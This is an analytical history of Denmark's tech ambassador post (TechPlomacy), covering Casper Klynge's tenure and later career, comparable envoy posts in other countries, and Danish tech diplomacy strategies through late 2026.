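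Klynge talked about artificial intelligence mainly as something governments had to prepare for. He told the Internet Health Report that AI and automation together would change white-collar as well as blue-collar work. In The Washington Diplomat he hoped for better diagnosis and treatment of cancer and expected new jobs to outnumber lost ones, but added, "We don't know." By October 2019 he was more concerned with competition and surveillance. After saying he was no expert, he told VentureBeat that Europe had plenty of good AI start-ups but that large companies bought them before they could grow. He thought China's access to data might give it an advantage, and that facial recognition could become a tool of control, as events in Hong Kong suggested. He asked much less of AI developers than of social media platforms.

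### The 2020 article

In a 2020 article in *The Hague Journal of Diplomacy*, Klynge and colleagues argue that fast-moving technology and the influence of multinational companies have left governments and foreign services with a "diplomatic deficit". They call for new coalitions of industry, governments and institutions.

The diagnosis is the same as in the interviews, but the emphasis is different. In 2019 Klynge told journalists about arrogant executives, whereas a diplomatic deficit is partly the diplomats' own problem, because it means that foreign services have failed to adapt. The remedy resembles the performance target he had worked to as ambassador. But the people making this assessment were judging their own work, which gave them an obvious reason to conclude that the idea was sound and needed more partners.

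*Diplomacy in the shadow of Silicon Valley*, published in 2021 or later by the Danish Institute for International Studies in Copenhagen, is more critical. It blames both the companies, which "did not want to engage in diplomatic relations", and Denmark, whose early ambitions it calls "far too broad and unrealistic". It recommends concentrating on inequality and moving beyond attempts to change companies by talking to their leaders. The charge against the companies is too sweeping, given how readily Microsoft talked to Klynge. The criticism of Denmark's ambitions is harder to dismiss, because Klynge's small office covered subjects from election interference to cancer treatment.

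Scholars have received the article well. Bjola and Kornprobst (2025), in *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, cite it and explain the rise of the field by the same two causes and the same "diplomatic deficit". They also write that technology companies are, "whether we like it or not", more powerful than most states. Klynge had used that phrase about the companies' influence in a 2017 podcast, which the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Denmark's #DigitalDiplomacy Podcast* quotes, and again in 2018 and 2019. The diagnosis has spread, but its repetition is not independent evidence that it is right.

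### Microsoft and later posts

On 17 January 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that Klynge would become its vice president for European government affairs. He would start in Brussels on 1 March, lead all the company's public policy work in Europe and report to Brad Smith. In the announcement, Klynge said that bringing industry and governments closer together was among the most important work of his career, and that Microsoft had shown leadership in "standing up to defend core democratic values".

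Klynge described his new job at Microsoft as a continuation of his old one. In *New crew, (almost) same mission*, he wrote that June, "I used to help governments better understand the tech industry", and said he was now helping Microsoft understand and support Europe's priorities. The essay keeps much of his old argument. He wrote that companies must live up to their commitments, that European policymakers would set the pace in holding them accountable, and that the EU deserved praise for working towards a law on AI. But he didn't repeat his demand for transparency or his view that companies change only under outside pressure. Instead, he asked readers to imagine how much worse the pandemic would have been without modern technology.

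The move shows that the two jobs had much in common and that a company could hire the experience Denmark had paid for, including detailed knowledge of how a European government prepares its demands.

At Microsoft he continued to speak in favour of regulation. Microsoft lists a May 2021 post he co-wrote, "Microsoft supports new rules for gatekeepers", about proposed EU rules for the largest platforms. According to Microsoft's *Casper Klynge shares his thoughts on tech regulation in Europe*, he also told an AI conference that year that it was a misconception that companies like his opposed regulation. This matched what he had said as ambassador, but it was now also his employer's position, and rules for gatekeepers would restrain Microsoft's rivals too.

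Klynge left Microsoft in December 2022, according to The Org's *Casper Klynge*, and spent nearly two years as a senior vice president at the Danish Chamber of Commerce. In August 2024, the American cloud security company Zscaler appointed him to lead its government partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Zscaler, 2024). This is his latest known post, and an undated company profile, Zscaler's *Casper Klynge*, adds public policy to the title. His work there includes "digital sovereignty initiatives", according to GovConExec's *Casper Klynge Joins Zscaler to Lead Government Partnerships Business*, which also lists him as a member of the Danish government's digitisation council. He joined the council in November 2022, while still at Microsoft, according to The Org.

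## What other governments did, and the Danish post since 2020

Politicians and officials abroad took an interest in the Danish idea before Klynge had started work. In May 2017 the British Labour Party's election manifesto promised a digital ambassador who, Gadd reported, would "liaise with technology companies to promote Britain as an attractive place for investment" and help start-ups grow. The pledge, as Gadd quotes it, does not mention privacy or personal data, which Samuelsen had put on the Danish agenda. Labour lost the election in June.

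In Singapore, Peter Ho, senior adviser to the Centre for Strategic Futures, said in a lecture that Denmark was acting "almost as if technology was its own country". Ho thought such an approach would build on Singapore's partnerships with foreign cities and regions, which helped connect them to international production networks. This comparison is more modest than Samuelsen's "new nations", because a government can deal directly with a city without treating it as a state.

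### Later posts and their origins

French President Emmanuel Macron soon gave David Martinon a similar title, ambassador for digital affairs. The Conversation wrote that Martinon was going to Silicon Valley, but the duties it listed make that doubtful. A diplomat could do most of the work on digital governance, international negotiations and support for digital companies' exports from Paris. Klynge later counted France among the countries Denmark had inspired, which is possible given the timing. But the French post was more like Feakin's in Australia, since much of the work was with other governments.

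Britain eventually appointed a technology envoy, under a Conservative government, in a post closer to Klynge's. Joe White was technology envoy to the United States and consul general in San Francisco, according to the Atlantic Council's *Tech ambassadors and democracy*. He had been an investor and entrepreneur, and told the Tony Blair Institute for *A Leaders' Guide to Building a Tech-Forward Foreign Policy* (2022) that his background let him act as a "translation layer" between technology businesses and policymakers. White dealt with the same companies as the Danes, but a consul general ranks below an ambassador. His remit was also limited to one country, while the Danish post had a global remit.

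Austria and Brazil combined the post of tech ambassador with a consular job. Martin Rauchbauer was Austria's tech ambassador and its consul in San Francisco. Eugenio Vargas Garcia was Brazil's tech ambassador and deputy consul general, as Buckup and Canazza noted in their World Economic Forum article *What is tech diplomacy and why does it matter?* (2023). This arrangement costs a government very little, though it probably leaves the diplomat less time for tech companies. The British, Austrian and Brazilian posts came after Denmark's and resemble it, so some imitation is likely, but the resemblance is the only evidence.

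The American and Chinese arrangements have separate origins. The US State Department set up an Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues in 2011, six years before TechPlomacy. The Tony Blair Institute reported that by 2022 the office could draw on more than 150 cyber-policy officers in American missions worldwide. It dealt mainly with other governments, for example in United Nations talks on how states should behave in cyberspace. The State Department was then preparing a larger bureau under an ambassador-at-large.

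China had about 140 science and technology diplomats in more than 50 countries, whose job was to find foreign technology and investment opportunities. They identified 642 potential opportunities between 2015 and 2020. Denmark has published nothing nearly as concrete, but possible acquisitions are much easier to count than changes in a company's conduct.

Most of this evidence dates from 2022 and 2023, so it can't show how many of the posts exist in 2026. A title added to a consul's job can lapse without notice when the consul leaves. Australia's post probably survives, since in 2026 the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs still described Australia as co-leader of a global network of cyber and tech ambassadors.

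### The European Union's office in San Francisco

The EU opened an office in San Francisco in September 2022 under Gerard de Graaf, an official who had overseen two new EU laws. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms can treat smaller businesses, and the Digital Services Act requires companies to combat harmful content. According to Buckup and Canazza, de Graaf told Bloomberg that guiding companies through both laws would be a key part of the job. Companies had a reason to talk to him because the EU can fine those that break these laws, a power Klynge did not have behind him.

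Denmark claims some of the credit for the EU's San Francisco office. In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's Strategy for Tech Diplomacy* (2024), the ministry wrote that Denmark had led the creation of EU digital diplomacy and won the support of all 27 member states for its vision. The EU launched its digital diplomacy in July 2022 with Council conclusions, and the launch included the decision to open the office.

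The support of all 27 member states is weak evidence of Danish influence, because the Council adopts conclusions by consensus, whoever proposes them. Still, Denmark had kept diplomats in Silicon Valley for five years by then, and other members plausibly listened to it on this subject. The EU office is the development that TechPlomacy is most likely to have helped bring about, although the claim that it did comes from the Danish side.

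### How many tech envoys there are

Published counts of tech diplomats measure different things. In March 2022 the Tony Blair Institute found 19 countries, mostly European, with a dedicated tech diplomat whom it could verify as active. It counted diplomats wherever they worked, including those who dealt mainly with security or with other governments. In February 2023 Buckup and Canazza put the number of "formal or acting" tech envoys in the San Francisco Bay Area at around 20, among more than 70 consulates. Their count covers only one region and includes people without a formal title, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether the number of tech diplomats grew. Under a third of the consulates in the area seem to have had anyone in the role.

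Diplo, which trains diplomats, covered 13 countries and the EU in its study of tech diplomacy in the Bay Area (Diplo, 2023). It also treated Bengaluru, Barcelona and Beijing as hubs.

The Danish ministry gives a higher figure of more than 30 countries, but this counts attendance at the Cyber and Tech Retreat, which Denmark and Australia have run in the Bay Area since 2019. A government can send a senior official there without having a tech envoy. The first retreat drew more than 20 countries, so interest has grown, or at least the two hosts have invited more countries.

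The programme also includes academics and talks on gaps in regulation, according to the ministry's *Cyber and Tech Retreat*. The retreat is a sensible response to Klynge's trouble getting access to executives, who may be more willing to meet 30 governments at once than a single Danish diplomat. In 2024 the ministry also planned to offer officials from selected partner countries short fellowships in Silicon Valley, so that they could use Denmark's contacts there.

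It is much less clear whether any of this changed what companies do. The ministry's accounts list meetings, participants and partnerships. The Tony Blair Institute surveyed what foreign ministries had set up, not how companies responded. Klynge's successor said in an interview that the industry had received her well. Buckup and Canazza quote her explanation that companies had realised it was "no longer a question of whether there's going to be regulation". If she is right, lawmakers in Brussels did more to improve the reception than the diplomats in California did.

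### A new ambassador and a more critical strategy

Denmark had no tech ambassador for nearly six months after Klynge left at the end of February 2020. In August the government appointed Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, then known as Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen. She was 33 and became the youngest ambassador in Danish history, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*. Unlike Klynge, she came from outside the foreign service. She had worked at the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, on getting companies, governments and civil society to put new technology to public use.

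Foreign Minister Kofod announced "a new strategy and a relaunch of the tech initiative" along with the appointment. He wanted a "tech version 2.0" with clearer goals, which suggested that the first version's goals had not been clear enough.

The strategy appeared in February 2021 and ran until 2023. Nordot summarised its three themes as the social responsibility of the large companies, the protection of democracy, and the security of Danish citizens. In its launch text, which ScandAsia carried as *Denmark launches new strategy for 'TechPlomacy'*, the government referred to "the darker sides of tech" and aimed for the rights and laws people have offline to hold online too. Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021) adds that Denmark intended to use its position in the EU to influence Europe's technological future, and that it wanted NATO to treat technology as a critical factor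 in security.

DIIS, the Danish research institute that had called the early ambitions unrealistic, rightly found the new strategy "more critical in tone". It also thought the buzzword TechPlomacy had become less prominent, but the ministry launched the strategy under that name and still had a department called Techplomacy in 2026.

The largest project of these years was Tech for Democracy, which Denmark launched in 2021 ahead of the first Summit for Democracy, which the United States convened. More than 200 governments, companies and civil society groups joined. They issued a joint statement, the Copenhagen Pledge, and formed more than ten "action coalitions" to work on subjects such as reliable information around elections and harassment of women online. The project ended with the second summit in 2023.

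The ministry brought together two hundred partners, a large number for a small foreign ministry. But joining commits a company to little, and in its 2024 strategy the ministry names no product or policy that a company changed as a result. An offshoot, the Digital Democracy Initiative, has more substance because the government gave it 300 million kroner for 2023 to 2026, or about 75 million a year. It is more development aid than diplomacy towards companies, since the money helps civil society groups in developing countries and regions in crisis use technology in their work for democracy and human rights.

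### The ambassador moves to Copenhagen

The ministry then moved the ambassador out of Silicon Valley. It announced in *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* that Meldgaard would work from Copenhagen from 1 August. The announcement has no year, but it must be from 2023, because it quotes Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who became foreign minister in December 2022, and describes the May 2024 strategy as still to come.

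The ministry's reasons were that technology had become a matter of security everywhere, and that Denmark needed to do more in Brussels, the Nordic countries, Asia and Africa. Meldgaard said the dialogue with American companies had reached "a level of maturity" that let the team in California handle the daily work. She would continue to visit regularly.

The move to Copenhagen reversed the 2017 decision to keep somebody senior near the companies, though Copenhagen is a better place for influencing Danish ministries and EU negotiations. By January 2024, the ministry's organisation chart listed Techplomacy as a department under Meldgaard, in the same part of the ministry as security policy (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The job then combined the work of an ambassador and a head of department.

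### The 2024 strategy

The strategy that followed in May 2024 has four priorities: dialogue with the industry on foreign and security policy, responsible governance of new technologies, security cooperation, and global norms and partnerships. The ministry divided each into three lines of work. Only one of the twelve is general dialogue with the large companies, which had been the main part of Klynge's job. Companies also come up under artificial intelligence, cyber security and NATO, so this count exaggerates the shift, but much of the work had moved to settings where governments negotiate with one another.

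Security concerns explain much of the change. The ministry pointed out that a private owner could decide whether Ukraine's army had internet access at the front, and warned that there were "no guarantees" that large companies would keep helping in future crises. In 2017 Denmark had mostly worried about what the companies' products did to society, but by 2024 it also worried about what would happen if the companies withdrew them. That risk makes good relations with companies more valuable, and it may make a government more hesitant to make forceful demands.

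The ministry had also become more concerned with European industry. The strategy ranks the world's 30 largest listed technology companies by market value in February 2024, and only two of them, the Dutch machine maker ASML and the German software company SAP, had their headquarters in the EU. Together they were worth $644 billion, about a fifth of Microsoft's value. The ministry wanted to help European firms grow, partly by lowering burdens and costs for companies in Europe. It did not explain how lowering burdens fits with stricter demands on the industry.

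The ministry still wanted companies to protect children online, counter disinformation and be more open about "black-box algorithms" and the data behind them. It went somewhat further on openness than Klynge, who in 2019 had not wanted companies to open up their algorithms.

Artificial intelligence and quantum technology received more attention than the other technologies. Quantum technology uses the physics of very small particles for computing, measurement and secure communication. On AI, the ministry planned to hire a specialist and to promote Danish priorities in international bodies and in talks with the leading developers. It wanted to address both short-term and long-term risks.

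Its plans for quantum technology were more concrete. It was setting up an international quantum hub inside the ministry, and Denmark had signed a quantum agreement with the United States in 2022 and hosted a NATO programme for quantum start-ups. The difference makes sense because Denmark has strong quantum research to offer partners, whereas on AI its best chance of influence is through EU law.

Jovan Kurbalija, the director of Diplo, went further in the article on Nordot, arguing that cyber security was the one policy area in which EU countries could still make their own laws, because the Lisbon Treaty makes an exception for it. This is too strong, since the treaty's exception is for national security and the EU has also passed laws on cyber security. But the EU had indeed settled most of the rules on AI jointly.

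### The end of the Beijing office

Beijing disappeared from the list of offices at some point in these years. ScandAsia (2020) reported that the Danish embassy there was looking forward to working with the new ambassador in August 2020, and the Tony Blair Institute still listed a Beijing office in March 2022. By October 2024, the ministry's *Team* page described staff only in Silicon Valley and Copenhagen, although its introduction still mentioned Beijing.

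The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' websites do not reliably show the exact date. In April 2026 the ministry still had a page online listing all three locations, while *The TechPlomacy Approach* listed only two in May. The staff had probably left by October 2024, and perhaps before 2022 if the Tony Blair Institute was relying on an old description.

There seems to be no public explanation for closing the office. The closure would fit the 2024 strategy, which emphasized "like-minded" countries and keeping European technology from competitors, but a staff shortage or pandemic travel restrictions would explain it equally well. Denmark gave up a permanent presence near the Chinese companies that Klynge had found more willing to discuss politics than the American ones.

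### The post in late 2026

Meldgaard's tenure was interrupted. In May 2025, a profile on the OECD's AI website listed the diplomat Ditte Bjerregaard as acting tech ambassador. Denmark was about to take over the presidency of the EU Council, a period the 2024 strategy had given special priority. Bjerregaard had been deputy tech ambassador for two years and had helped establish the quantum hub, according to IDSF's *Speaker Profile*. Meldgaard had returned to the post by July 2026, when the ministry's *Meet the Ambassador* page named her as tech ambassador.

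She left the following month. Computerworld's *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026), published on 7 September, reported that she had started three weeks earlier as commercial director of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish company that works on light-based quantum technology and grew out of research at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. Denmark's first two tech ambassadors have both gone on to technology companies. Klynge joined one of the American giants he had been sent to deal with, and Meldgaard joined a firm in the Danish quantum industry, which the ministry had been promoting abroad.

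The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) organisation chart of 5 August lists Meldgaard as in charge of the Techplomacy department. The ministry's chart of 21 August lists Louise Lund Henneberg in her place, in an acting capacity. Henneberg is a career diplomat who led the quantum hub and then became acting deputy director of the tech ambassador's office, according to V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*.

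As of early December 2026 the ministry does not appear to have announced a permanent successor. It is unclear whether Henneberg has the title of acting ambassador, as Bjerregaard did, or only runs the department. The ministry took nearly six months to replace Klynge, so a vacancy of three and a half months is little evidence of its intentions.
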